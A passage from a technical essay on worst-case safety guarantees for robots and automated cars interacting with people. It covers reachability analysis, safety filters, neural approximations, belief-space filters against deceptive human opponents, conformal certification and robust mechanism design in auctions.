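The game is harder for the robot when it must commit to several actions at once. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, Christie and Losey (2025) have the robot choose a sequence of actions, then assume the human responds with the worst possible sequence. The robot replans at every step, but each plan does not account for its ability to react later.

Letting the person choose afresh at every moment introduces a different kind of pessimism. Mitchell and colleagues warn that their treatment lets an unknown quantity change arbitrarily over time, which may be too pessimistic when the quantity is constant or changes slowly. For example, a person who walks with a stick has a fairly stable top speed, but a bound that covers all adults allows for a sprint at any moment. As a machine observes the person, it can reduce this pessimism by narrowing the set of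 values it treats as possible.

### Avoiding everywhere a person could go

Set-based prediction uses a bound to find everywhere the other party could go, called the forward reachable set, and keeps the machine out of it. The recursion instead works backward from failures to find the unsafe states that could lead to them, called the backward reachable set. In practice, the important difference is whether the calculation allows for the machine's future reactions.

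Suppose the robot in the corridor is moving at speed 1 and plans to continue for five steps. If it fixes all five steps in advance and stays clear of everywhere the person could reach, it needs a gap of 11 cells. The robot uses five, the person may use five, and one must remain. With the backward calculation, the robot needs only 3 cells to take the next step, because it can still stop after seeing what the person does.

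Planners that use forward sets can reduce this loss by replanning often and always keeping a safe stop available. A robot that planned one step at speed 1 followed by a stop would also need just 3 cells. The loss is harder to avoid when the right reaction depends on which way the person goes. For example, a driver in the next lane might swerve left or right. A forward set soon covers both sides, even though a car that detects the start of the swerve may have time to move the other way.

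Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, chose backward sets for this reason and because they wanted the car to react quickly. Their planner updated its trajectory about three times a second, too slow for a sudden swerve. They calculated V beforehand and stored it in a table, so the car's controller could look up the danger and respond 100 times a second.

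### Safety filters

A safety filter overrides the machine's intended action when that action would take the system out of the safe set. Before each action, the filter checks whether the worst possible next state still has a value of at least zero. It can be added to any planner, even one based on an unreliable forecast of human behavior, because the guarantee depends only on the filter.

In the corridor game with a person who closes up to one cell per step, suppose the robot is moving at speed 3 with a gap of 10. If the planner commands speed 4, the filter blocks it because the gap could shrink to 5, and speed 4 requires a gap of at least 10. The filter permits holding speed 3 because the gap could shrink only to 6, the minimum for that speed. At a gap of 9, the robot has to brake.

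Filters differ in what they do when they intervene. A switching filter takes the best evasive action until the danger has passed. Leung and colleagues instead let the controller choose any action that would keep V from falling, and it picked the one that best followed the original plan. They wanted the car to still be able to nudge toward a neighboring car, as drivers do to signal that they want to merge.

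They tested this on X1, a full-size experimental car at Stanford University. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited distance, like vehicles joining and leaving a highway. In most trials the other car was virtual and a person steered it with a joystick, so nobody could get hurt. The average speed was about 8 metres per second. The admissible behavior set for the human-driven car contained every maneuver within roughly the same power, steering and friction limits as X1, with no assumptions about traffic rules or the driver's intentions.

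When the human driver swerved carelessly across, the controller without a filter did not react. The switching filter braked hard and swerved far outside the lane. The filter that stayed close to the plan was almost as safe as the switching filter and almost as gentle as the controller without a filter. In one simulation, Leung and colleagues tried a controller that predicted the other car would keep its current speed and heading. The other car curved toward it instead, and they collided.

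However, the guarantee did not hold. In the trials, V fell below zero with both filters, in some cases from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. The cars did not necessarily crash when this happened. A value of −0.3 means roughly that they would overlap by 30 centimetres if, from that moment, the human driver did everything possible to cause a crash and the robot did everything possible to avoid one.

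Leung and colleagues traced the problem mainly to their model of the robot car. The calculation assumed that the car could change its steering angle instantly, but the real steering took about two seconds to turn from one limit to the other. The bound on the human driver did not cause the problem and was, if anything, too generous, because it let the human-driven car change the curvature of its path instantly. As a result, the robot sometimes swerved away from a car that was staying in its lane.

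A larger safety buffer would not have solved this. The filter began to act when V fell to 0.05. Starting it above 0.5 might have given the steering time to catch up, but V was only about 0.5 when the two cars drove normally side by side. With a threshold that high, the robot could never have swapped lanes, even beside a considerate driver.

The calculation also relied on the human-driven car being no faster or more capable than the robot car. If the human-driven car can always catch up, the unsafe set may keep growing as the calculation covers a longer period, and engineers can guarantee safety only for a limited time.

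Safety is harder to guarantee with several cars nearby. Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020), in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, start from an example that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also described, a boxed-in highway car that no filter can protect. They therefore give the planner access to V as well, so that it can avoid getting boxed in. To keep the calculation manageable, they compute V for each pair of cars separately. This weakens the guarantee, because a swerve that avoids one car may hit another.

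When no action is provably safe, the machine must still act. Leung and colleagues suggest measuring failures by severity, for example by impact energy, so that a car that can't rule out a crash would choose a slow or glancing one.

### Why grids stop at about six or seven dimensions

A computer usually stores V on a grid, with one value for each combination of the state variables. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable takes ten values, three variables need a thousand points and ten variables need ten billion.

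In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could explore problems with up to three variables interactively, and problems with four or five were slow but feasible. Leung and colleagues needed seven variables: the relative position of the two cars (two numbers), their relative heading, the robot car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, and the other car's speed. Their grid had about 10 million points, and the computation took roughly 70 hours on an eight-core processor. An earlier version of the work, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018), reported about 16 hours for a grid of the same size on a slightly faster processor.

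Even that grid was coarse, with neighboring points 2.5 metres apart along the road. Halving the spacing in all seven dimensions would multiply the number of points by 128 and, at the same time per point, lengthen the calculation from 70 hours to more than a year. Fixing the steering model would have required one or two more variables. Adding two, with nine values each, would multiply the original grid by 81 and lengthen the 70-hour calculation to about eight months.

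Bansal and colleagues describe methods that split a large problem into several small, easier ones when parts of the system move independently enough. But people in a shared space tend to affect each other and the machine, which makes splitting difficult.

Christie and Losey tested two simulated robot arms, one of which played the human. The state had 26 variables, and they could not compute the exact solution. Even for their simpler driving example, computing the exact solution took more than an hour. Their alternative starts from a simplified version of the game that a computer can solve directly, then improves the robot's plan by random search while a second search looks for the most harmful human reply. This is fast enough to run during an interaction. However, a search that stops after a limited number of tries may miss the worst reply and so underestimate how dangerous the plan is.

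Christie and Losey also let the designer limit how far the imagined human may depart from a predicted path. In simulations with one to ten people, a looser limit led to fewer collisions but longer routes.

### Neural approximations

A neural network can represent V without a grid. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation at sampled states. ISAACS, which Kai-Chieh Hsu, Duy Nguyen and Jaime Fisac published in 2023, trains two opponents against each other, one to keep the system safe and the other to make it fail.

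Neural safety filters avoid the need to visit every combination of variables. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports that they have handled tens and even hundreds of continuous variables, whereas grid methods can typically handle at most six.

A safe set computed with a neural network does not come with a proof that it is safe. The network may assign a safe (positive) value to a state from which a person could cause a collision. A low average error during training does not rule this out, because the error may be concentrated in rare situations that the training barely covered. Training against a learned opponent has a similar problem. If the opponent never discovers the most harmful sequence of actions, the machine learns to be safe only against a weaker opponent, although the guarantee is supposed to cover every behavior in the admissible set.

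Grid calculations aren't perfectly rigorous either. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that their numerical method did not guarantee errors on the safe side. But engineers can check the effect of these errors by refining the grid, which they know covers the whole space, while they have no equally simple check for a network.

One of the two main ways to recover some assurance is to treat the network's proposed escape as untrusted and verify it while the machine is running, for example by calculating every state the system could reach if it followed that escape. ISAACS supports this kind of check. The check covers only the next stretch of time from the current state, which is much easier than covering all states, but it has to finish before the machine acts.

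The other way is to test the network on randomly sampled states and derive a statistical limit on how often it is wrong. This gives a probabilistic guarantee for the distribution used in sampling. People may bring about states where the network is wrong more often than that distribution suggests, particularly if they are trying to cause trouble. The guarantee therefore depends on how often states occur, which a worst-case bound was meant to avoid.

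### The motorsport study

Oh and colleagues tested a neural filter on people in a detailed racing simulator. The person in their study was the driver whose actions the filter could change, not someone the machine had to avoid. This simplifies the recursion to

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The safety computation does not take a minimum over the driver's actions, because the filter can override any of them. A safety filter on a person's own controls therefore needs no bound on that person's behavior, but it still needs assumptions about everyone else on the track.

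The margin was the distance to the track's edge or the nearest other car, whichever was closer. The network received 133 numbers at each moment, far too many for a grid, and trained for more than three weeks. It learned by trial and error, so the researchers did not need the simulator's equations of motion.

They compared two filters based on the same network. The last-resort filter did nothing until the car reached the edge of the safe set and then took over completely. The other, which they call a human-centered filter, chose the action closest to the driver's own that would keep V to at least 0.7 times its value before the action.

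In the corridor game, a filter that acts only at the edge of the safe set lets the robot hold speed 3 until the gap falls below 10 cells. With the factor of 0.7, the robot has to start braking when the gap falls below 20. The racing filter applied its rule 30 times a second, so its corrections could be much smaller and more gradual than the corridor robot's.

The study had 83 unpaid participants, recruited at a university and online. Twenty-nine drove with the human-centered filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with no filter. The groups had similar driving experience on average. Everyone drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit against a slower car, first for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with their group's assistance, if any, and then for another five minutes without help. Before the ten-minute session, the researchers told all participants only that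 they might receive AI assistance, so that any effect of expecting help would appear in the unassisted group too.

Drivers with the human-centered filter had almost no failures, and they left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer collisions, but that difference was not statistically significant. The difference in failures between the two filters was not significant either.

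Drivers reported more control and a smoother ride with the human-centered filter than with the last-resort filter. The human-centered filter intervened during 30.3 percent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 percent for the last-resort filter, but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305, where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1). The size of the interventions apparently mattered more to drivers than how often they occurred.

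The low failure rate is evidence about these drivers on this track, and Oh and colleagues do not present it as a proof. When the filter searched the whole range of actions using only the network's estimates, its safety record was unsatisfactory, although the same search would have been safe with an exact V. The researchers brought failures close to zero by limiting the search to actions between the driver's input and the escape that a second network recommended.

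There were also signs that drivers might come to depend on the help. In the last session, average lap times got worse in both groups that had lost their filter, while the unassisted group kept improving. These differences were not statistically significant either, and five minutes is a short time to measure driving skill.

Oh and colleagues also made no worst-case assumption about the other car. They trained the filter against the simulator's ordinary opponents, because a hostile opponent could easily sideswipe a car driving next to it, and a filter that guarded against this would never let the driver overtake. They accepted that they could not guarantee a race without collisions.

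## Narrowing the bound by watching the person

Oh and colleagues dropped the worst-case assumption about the other racing car altogether. A less drastic option is to start each encounter with a wide set of admissible behaviors and shrink it as the machine observes the particular person.

A robot that sees someone run at 4 metres per second has proof that they can, but seeing them walk for a minute doesn't prove that they can't run. Observation can therefore widen a bound with certainty, but it can usually narrow one only through a model of how people choose their actions, and the narrower bound is no more reliable than that model.

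### Model confidence

A common model gives each action h that a person could take in situation x a score Q(x, h), which is higher the better the action serves the person's presumed goal. The probability of the action is then

P(h | x) = exp(β Q(x, h)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, h′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions h′. If β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best one.

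Researchers traditionally interpret β as a measure of how rational the person is. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead interprets it as a measure of how well the model fits the person's behavior. For example, a woman who walks around a coffee spill appears irrational under a model that predicts she will walk straight to the door, but the prediction is wrong because the robot's map omits the spill.

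Their robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule whenever it observes the person. Steps toward the presumed goal make high values more probable, which narrows the forecast of where the person will be next. Unexpected steps make low values more probable, which spreads the forecast over more of the room.

To test this, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small quadcopter flying around them. When people had to avoid the spill, the robot that adjusted its confidence almost always kept a safe distance, while robots with a fixed high or low β came closer. It also reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the robot's list, all three robots kept similar distances, but the one that adjusted its confidence arrived several seconds sooner.

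The result is still a forecast, so the safety claim is probabilistic. The planner rejected paths with more than a 1 percent risk of collision, but to save time it checked each moment separately and ignored how the risks add up. A path with ten moments of 0.9 percent risk would pass, although the total risk could be as high as 9 percent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this check is optimistic, and they rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

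### Dropping unlikely actions

A forecast can also define a set of possible actions. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) drop every action whose probability is below a cutoff and treat the rest as equally possible.

Suppose a person can walk toward a door, sideways or away from it, with scores of 0, −1 and −2. The probabilities are about 95, 4.7 and 0.2 percent if β is 3, and one third each if β is 0. A robot that is 99 percent sure that β is 3 rather than 0 gives walking away a probability of about 0.6 percent, so it drops that action if its cutoff is 1 percent. If the person then steps sideways, the robot's confidence that β is 3 falls to 93 percent, the probability of walking away rises to 2.4 percent, and the action returns to the set. But the robot has not allowed for a person who turns around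 without stepping sideways first.

Bansal and colleagues state that dropping actions is sound when every action likely enough to pass the cutoff given the person's true goal also passes it given the robot's current beliefs. The robot's probabilities can be wrong in other ways. Even when this condition holds, the set covers only people who never do anything unlikely for someone with their goal.

This means the set can include behavior that is unlikely under the forecast it comes from. In one example, a robot's model assumes that a person will walk to one of two goals, but the person walks straight between them. Each step straight ahead is fairly likely under either goal, so the path stays in the set. A full probabilistic forecast gives a long walk down the middle a low probability, because the model assumes the person will eventually commit to one goal. In simulation, the robot collided with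 the person when it used the forecast but not when it used the set.

### The delay before the bound widens again

If the person stops behaving as the model expects, the machine needs time to detect this. The corridor game shows how little time it may have. A robot at speed 3 needs a gap of 4 cells if the person stands still and 6 if the person may close one cell per step. Suppose the robot has narrowed its bound after watching the person stand still, and is now 4 cells away. It brakes to speed 2, and the person takes one step forward, which leaves a gap of 1. The robot can now widen its bound, but even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will touch the person while still moving.

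Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how long a robot takes to detect that its model of a person is wrong. They treated the robot's belief as a physical quantity that changes with the person's actions, so the reachability methods that find where a car can go could also find what the robot can come to believe, and when. In a simulated bookstore, the minimum time for a robot that started undecided about its model to become 90 percent sure that the model was wrong ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person stood. The simulated person walked at 0.6 metres per second and could cover between 0.5 and 1.6 metres in that time.

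Those figures assume that the person moves in the most revealing way. Someone in the open space near the door can walk directly away from it, which clearly shows that they aren't heading there, but in a cramped corner, every free path could still lead to the door. A robot that starts out confident in its model also takes longer to revise it.

It can also take a robot a while to work out what a person is doing. Bansal and colleagues consider a robot that initially assigns a 90 percent probability to a person wandering at random, when the person is actually walking roughly straight. The robot becomes confident that the person is walking roughly straight after 3.2 seconds if the person walks perfectly straight, but after 11.2 seconds if the person keeps veering by 15 degrees, the most misleading behavior above the cutoff. In a similar calculation by Bajcsy and colleagues, the most deceptive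 way to walk to a goal was a zigzag.

A planner can guard against everything a person might do until the longest time it could need to learn their goal has passed. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a car turning left while an oncoming driver might go straight or turn. A car that guarded against both possibilities throughout finished on average 6.88 metres short of its goal. One that began with even odds and committed to a guess after a third of a second finished slightly closer to its goal, but on average the two cars overlapped by 0.76 metres. A car that guarded against both possibilities only until the worst-case learning time had passed finished 3.42 metres short and stayed 0.55 metres clear of the other car. The calculation of that time still limited how deceptive the driver could be, because it excluded maneuvers with less than a 27 percent probability given the driver's true goal.

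Faster computers remove only part of the delay. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses a graphics processor to update a confidence-aware forecast for one person about 125 times a second. The system still ran at 11 updates a second with five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room.

At first the forecasts filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious. Lu and colleagues therefore ruled out fast walking for anyone the camera detected as stationary. That freed up space, but it narrows the bound unsoundly, because a person standing still can start walking at any moment. The robot had some near misses, which the researchers attribute to tracking errors and to people moving in ways the model did not capture.

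### Leaders and followers

Models that ignore the robot's effect on people fit traffic poorly, because drivers constantly adjust to each other. A driver who slows down to let a car merge looks irrational under a model that assumes drivers care only about their own progress. The robot then lowers its confidence in the model and returns to the full bound, even though the driver is cooperating.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore models each driver as a leader or a follower. A leader chooses a plan expecting the other driver to adapt to it, and a follower adapts. The automated car watches the other driver for a short time and estimates both the role and β. It discards very unlikely future paths, then takes the most extreme acceleration and steering in the remaining paths as its new bound.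 The usual worst-case game runs within that bound. If neither role explains the driver's behavior, β falls, all paths become about equally likely, and the car returns to the full physical bound.

In simulated roundabouts, a filter with the full bound overrode the planner 23.3 percent of the time when the other driver followed the model. The adaptive bound reduced this to 4.7 percent. With a distracted driver who held the controls constant, the rate barely changed (42.1 against 41.7 percent), as it should when the driver does not follow the model. There were no collisions with either bound.

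Both the roles and the confidence estimate mattered. When Tian and colleagues removed only the confidence estimate, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25 percent of encounters. When they removed only the roles, the filter overrode the planner 24.7 percent of the time even with a cooperative driver, about as often as with the full bound.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence because the researchers ran only 20 encounters for each kind of driver. If the true collision rate were 14 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no collisions in 20 encounters.

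Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The adaptive bound flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the full bound did, but it still flagged some that the drivers had handled without help. Even a bound fitted afterwards to what the other driver actually did was more cautious than real drivers are. The researchers attribute this partly to the worst-case game.

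### Playing the game over beliefs

The adaptive bound changes as the car learns, but each safety calculation assumes that the car will learn nothing more. This can make the car too cautious, because it plans as though its current uncertainty will last for the whole encounter. It can also make the car not cautious enough, because it may rule out an action that the person could take two seconds later.

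Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, deal with this by adding the machine's belief to the state of the game. The belief b is a list of probabilities, one for each type of person the designer has considered. Each type has its own set of admissible actions. The inferred set H(x, b) contains every action that is admissible for at least one type whose probability is above a cutoff. The recursion becomes

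V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over u of [ min over h in H(x, b) of V(x′, b′) ] },

where x′ is the next physical situation and b′ is the belief after the machine has observed the person's action h. The person's worst move now has two effects. It changes the distance between the two, and it changes what the machine will allow for next. A safety filter that uses this V is a belief-space filter.

The filter's guarantee depends on the assumption that the person's actual next action is always in the inferred set, which Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds and the computer solves the recursion exactly, a machine that starts in the safe set can stay there whichever action in the inferred set the person takes. With a cutoff of zero, the filter never drops a type, so it has to guard against all of them.

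The planner can reconsider types that fall below the cutoff. In one simulation, the car began with a 92 percent belief that the person had a goal that didn't involve crossing, and a 1 percent belief in each of the other goals, below the cutoff of 5 percent. The person crossed anyway and later changed direction abruptly, which violated the inference hypothesis. The car still updated its belief in time to avoid a collision, while a car whose planner permanently discarded unlikely goals collided.

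### A person who hides their type

In the main test, a car has to pass a person who is crossing the road on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that the rider stands on. A pedestrian can cross in either direction at up to 2 metres per second, while a Segway rider can reach 8 metres per second but only in one direction. The car also considers nine places where the person might be going. Together with the positions and motion of the car and the person, this makes 18 variables, too many for a grid, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate V. They also trained the opponent to cause failures.

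The opponent learned to deceive the car. The car updates its belief by comparing the person's speed with the average for each type, zero for a pedestrian and 4 metres per second for a Segway rider. Suppose that speeds vary around both averages with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second (an invented figure) and that the car starts with even odds. If the person moves at 1 metre per second in the Segway's direction, the probability of a pedestrian rises to 73 percent. If the person then moves at 3 metres per second, it falls back to 50 percent. By alternating between these speeds, the opponent can keep both types above the cutoff of 20 percent, so the car has to keep allowing for a sudden speed of 8 metres per second.

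Part of the weakness is in the update rule. A speed of 3 metres per second is impossible for a pedestrian under the stated limits, but the rule treats it as only somewhat less likely.

Deception also restricts the opponent, who has to keep making moves that fit both types, and the car can exploit this. In one run, the opponent alternated between the two kinds of movement for 4.4 seconds. When the car then steered left, the opponent moved to block it in a direction that only a pedestrian could go. This ruled out a fast Segway, so the car turned right and passed in front.

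*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) reports 1,000 trials of this scenario against an adversarial opponent. A filter that used only the physical state was safe in 77.7 percent of trials and finished the task in 37.6 percent. The belief-space filter was safe in 94.3 percent and finished in 99.8 percent.

The completion rates seem to count all trials that did not run out of time, including failures, since the 99.8 percent completion rate is higher than the 94.3 percent safety rate. Hu and colleagues reported the same safety figures in 2023, along with a stricter count of trials that were both safe and on time. By that count, the belief-space approach succeeded in 94.1 percent of trials and the physical one in 15.4 percent.

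In the matching 2023 trials, the simulation forced the opponent to stay inside the inferred set, so the inference hypothesis was true by construction. Hu and colleagues also tried other opponents, with 1,000 trials each:

| Simulated person | Belief-space: failed | Physical only: failed | Physical only: failed or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to a goal, with some randomness | 0.5% | 5.2% | 54.5% |
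| Adversary that ignores the car's beliefs | 1.0% | 7.4% | 81.2% |
| Adversary that exploits beliefs, kept inside the inferred set | 5.7% | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| The same adversary, free to leave the inferred set | 36.4% | 8.1% | 84.4% |

Once the adversary could leave the inferred set, the belief-space policy failed more than six times as often and did much worse than the physical one. The comparison may make the physical policy look better than it is, because the adversary had learned to beat the belief-space car.

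Oddly, the physical policy failed more often in the other three rows, even though it guards against more behavior. The likely causes are errors in the neural approximation and trials that began in situations where no policy could guarantee safety against the wider set of behavior.

A simpler version with five variables, which the researchers could solve accurately on a grid, supports this explanation. The physical policy never failed. The belief-space policy, which uses the narrower bound, also never failed while the inference hypothesis held, and it took about a quarter less time, averaging 4.7 seconds instead of 6.3. But when the opponent could also act outside that bound, as a type to which the car assigned as little as 5 percent probability, the belief-space policy failed in 3.3 percent of trials.

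More sophisticated forecasters can still be deceived. In another test, Hu and colleagues used a neural network trained on real traffic recordings to predict what an oncoming car would do at an intersection. Small changes in that car's driving could shift the predictions quickly and sharply, and the simulated opponent used this to intercept the automated car.

### Certifying the filter with conformal prediction

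Hu wanted a guarantee for the neural belief-space filter without assuming perfect inference or an exact V. He used conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds the next result using past ones.

Suppose an engineer has recorded a forecaster's error on 99 occasions, and a 100th occasion arises in the same way. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is a 95 percent chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. This holds for any forecaster and any pattern of errors, as long as the occasions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities.

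For a safety filter, the engineer simulates N encounters and records the smallest safety margin in each. A negative margin means a failure. If k encounters fail, the same ranking argument gives the next one a chance of at least (N − k)/(N + 1) of being safe, averaged over all the samples that the engineer might have drawn. The engineer's own sample may have been lucky, however. To allow for this, Hu finds a failure rate ε that satisfies

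Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ 0.00001,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. If the true rate were higher than ε, a record this good would turn up less than once in 100,000 attempts.

Hu ran 20,000 simulated encounters of 10 seconds each, from random starting points in the learned safe set. The filter failed in 438, so it was safe in 97.81 percent. After allowing for sampling error, the certified safety rate was 97.34 percent.

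Most unsafe encounters occurred when inference failed. The opponent acted outside the inferred set in 475 encounters, and 338 of these were unsafe. Of the other 19,525 encounters, 100 were unsafe, or about 0.5 percent. Demanding a larger safety margin everywhere raised the certified figure to 98.7 percent, but it also shrinks the safe set where inference works well.

Hu instead trained a classifier to predict, from the starting point, whether the inference hypothesis would hold for the whole encounter. It rejected 4.67 percent of starting points and misclassified 0.92 percent. In another 20,000 encounters from starting points the classifier accepted, 107 failed, and the certified figure rose to 99.21 percent. Without the classifier, the filter would have had to reject far more encounters to reach the same figure.

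### What is left of the worst case

The conformal certificate covers a single behavior h, the policy that the simulated opponent had learned, whereas the original guarantee covered every h in the admissible behavior set. Under the certificate, this opponent will cause a failure in at most 0.79 percent of encounters, averaged over the trusted starting points. Hu states that this bound does not extend to all admissible opponents. The certificate also assumes that the filter does not itself change how people behave.

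He argues that the test is still useful, because an opponent trained to cause failures creates harder situations than ordinary people do. The 2023 results partly support him, since the belief-space policy failed in only 0.5 percent of trials with a person walking to a goal. But it failed in 36.4 percent when the adversary could leave the inferred set, so its failure rate depends heavily on who it meets. A learned adversary may also have missed a better attack. And a child who runs back for a dropped toy may do something that fits none of the types on the designer's list, so the child can't be treated as a milder version of the adversary.

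The certified failure rate, up to one in about 127 encounters with this opponent, is also high for a safety-critical system. To certify one in 10,000, the figure in Dalrymple's example of a safety specification, an engineer would need about 115,000 simulated encounters without a failure. Running that many simulations is feasible, but the filter would have to fail far less often than one that failed 107 times in 20,000.

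A true worst-case guarantee holds only under the conditions of the five-variable example, when V is computed accurately and the inference hypothesis is correct. It then covers every action in the inferred set. For everything else, the machine needs a fallback. Hu suggests a more conservative filter that ignores beliefs or, in an assisted car, handing control back to the driver. The certificate does not cover encounters the classifier rejects, so the overall risk depends on how good the fallback is.

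The fallback also has to start in time, which depends on the classifier. Of the 107 remaining failures, 101 happened in encounters where the classifier wrongly predicted that inference would work.

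## Designing rules whose guarantees do not depend on people's beliefs

A self-driving car has to infer what a pedestrian wants, and Hu's filter failed mostly when that inference was wrong. The designer of an auction, contract or voting system has more control because they decide what each choice leads to. If the rules create the right incentives, the bound on behavior holds as long as participants make their best choice, whatever they believe about each other.

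Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism, and the study of how to choose the rules mechanism design.

### An auction with three bidders

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla want the same bicycle. It is worth $10 to Ana, $8 to Ben and $5 to Carla, and each knows only their own value. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analyzed in 1961, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, Ana wins, pays $8 and gains $2.

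Let p be the highest bid among Ana's rivals. If Ana bids her true value of $10, she wins whenever p is below $10, pays p, and gains 10 − p. Raising her bid to $11 changes the result only when p is between $10 and $11, and then she pays more than the bicycle is worth to her. Lowering her bid to $9 changes the result only when p is between $9 and $10, and then she loses a bicycle she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. The argument works for any p, so bidding her true value is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever everyone else does.

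Ana has no such strategy in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. She should bid just over $8 if she expects Ben to bid $8, and just over $5 if she thinks he will not turn up.

The admissible behavior set for the second-price auction therefore contains a single bid for each value a person might have. The bicycle is guaranteed to go to whoever values it most, for all combinations of values and beliefs. This guarantee assumes that the bidders have no dealings with each other outside the auction. Li (2017) points out in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that participants often lose their dominant strategies if they can pay each other afterwards or damage a rival's property.

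### Rules that rely on beliefs

Many theoretical mechanisms depend on what people believe. Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, start from the economist Robert Wilson's criticism that applied game theory relies too heavily on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Auction theorists often assume that the probabilities of bidders' values are common knowledge.

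An invented example shows how a seller can use that assumption. Two bidders each value an item at either $10 or $20, and each thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other has the same value. The seller attaches a bet to any report of $10, which pays the bidder $5 if the rival also reports $10 and costs the bidder $20 if the rival reports $20.

For someone whose value really is $10, the bet breaks even on average, since 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. Someone whose value is $20 but who pretends it is $10 loses an average of $15 on the bet, more than the $10 they could gain from a lower price. The seller can therefore charge high-value bidders nearly everything the item is worth to them. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller who knows how values are correlated can usually do this.

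But suppose a bidder with a value of $10 thinks the chance of a match is 70 percent instead of 80. The bet now costs them $2.50 on average, so they stay away, and the seller loses a customer because of a modest error about beliefs.

Robust mechanism design is the search for rules that work whatever participants believe, including about each other's beliefs. In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) asked when this requirement forces the designer to use ex post implementation. Under ex post implementation, honesty is each person's best choice whatever private information the others have, as long as the others are honest too. When each person's value depends only on their own information, this is the same as making honesty a dominant strategy.

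If a rule works for every belief, it must work for a bidder who is certain that the others have some particular values. Honesty must then be the bidder's best choice against those values, and the same reasoning applies to every other combination of values. Conversely, a choice that is best against every combination is also best on average under any belief.

This reasoning applies only when the designer wants one specific outcome for each combination of values. Bergemann and Morris show that the equivalence also holds when people's preferences are linear in money and the designer can set payments freely. It can fail when several outcomes are acceptable, because the designer may then let people's beliefs determine which one occurs. It can also fail when the payments must add up to zero.

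Requiring a rule to succeed under every belief can leave the designer with no rule. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) studies a planner who wants to give a good to the person who values it most, without using payments. Each person knows their own value and those of their contacts, and everyone benefits somewhat when the good goes to a person with a higher value. A rule that succeeds in every equilibrium under every belief exists only if at least two people are in contact with everyone else. The planner can then compare what those two report about each other and withhold part of the good if they disagree.

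One such person is enough if people never completely rule out any possibility about the others. Makihara notes that many organizations have one member who knows everyone, such as a supervisor, but few have two.

Designers can also relax the requirement on beliefs a little. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, by Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li, considers rules under which people need a view about others' preferences but not about their beliefs. These rules can be more flexible than dominant-strategy ones in voting and trade between one buyer and one seller.

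### Revenue guarantees when the seller knows little

A seller might accept the risk of relying on beliefs if doing so raised revenue enough. Chung and Ely considered a seller who knows how likely each combination of values is but not what the bidders believe about each other. Under a regularity condition on the distribution of values, the best dominant-strategy auction has the highest worst-case expected revenue of any mechanism, although more elaborate rules, such as the bet above, may earn more under some beliefs.

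Chen and Li (2018) extended the result beyond single-item auctions in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*. Their main condition is roughly that a person's most tempting lie does not depend on what the others report.

Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, find a similar condition behind many such results. In one example, a firm divides resources among several divisions on a manager's advice. The firm has data on how often each division needs more, but no idea how the manager weighs one division against another. A knowledge-based mechanism uses only the information for which the designer has probabilities, so here it would base each division's allocation on that division's needs alone.

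Zhang and Zhou prove that such a rule has the best worst case under two conditions. First, managers who face the same needs but have different priorities must all find the same lie most tempting. Second, the possible priorities must be varied enough to include a kind of average manager, whom the firm cannot exploit by asking about priorities. If different managers find different lies most tempting, the firm can sometimes do better by asking. The analysis also assumes that the manager's priorities, which the firm may not know, affect the firm only through the resulting allocation.

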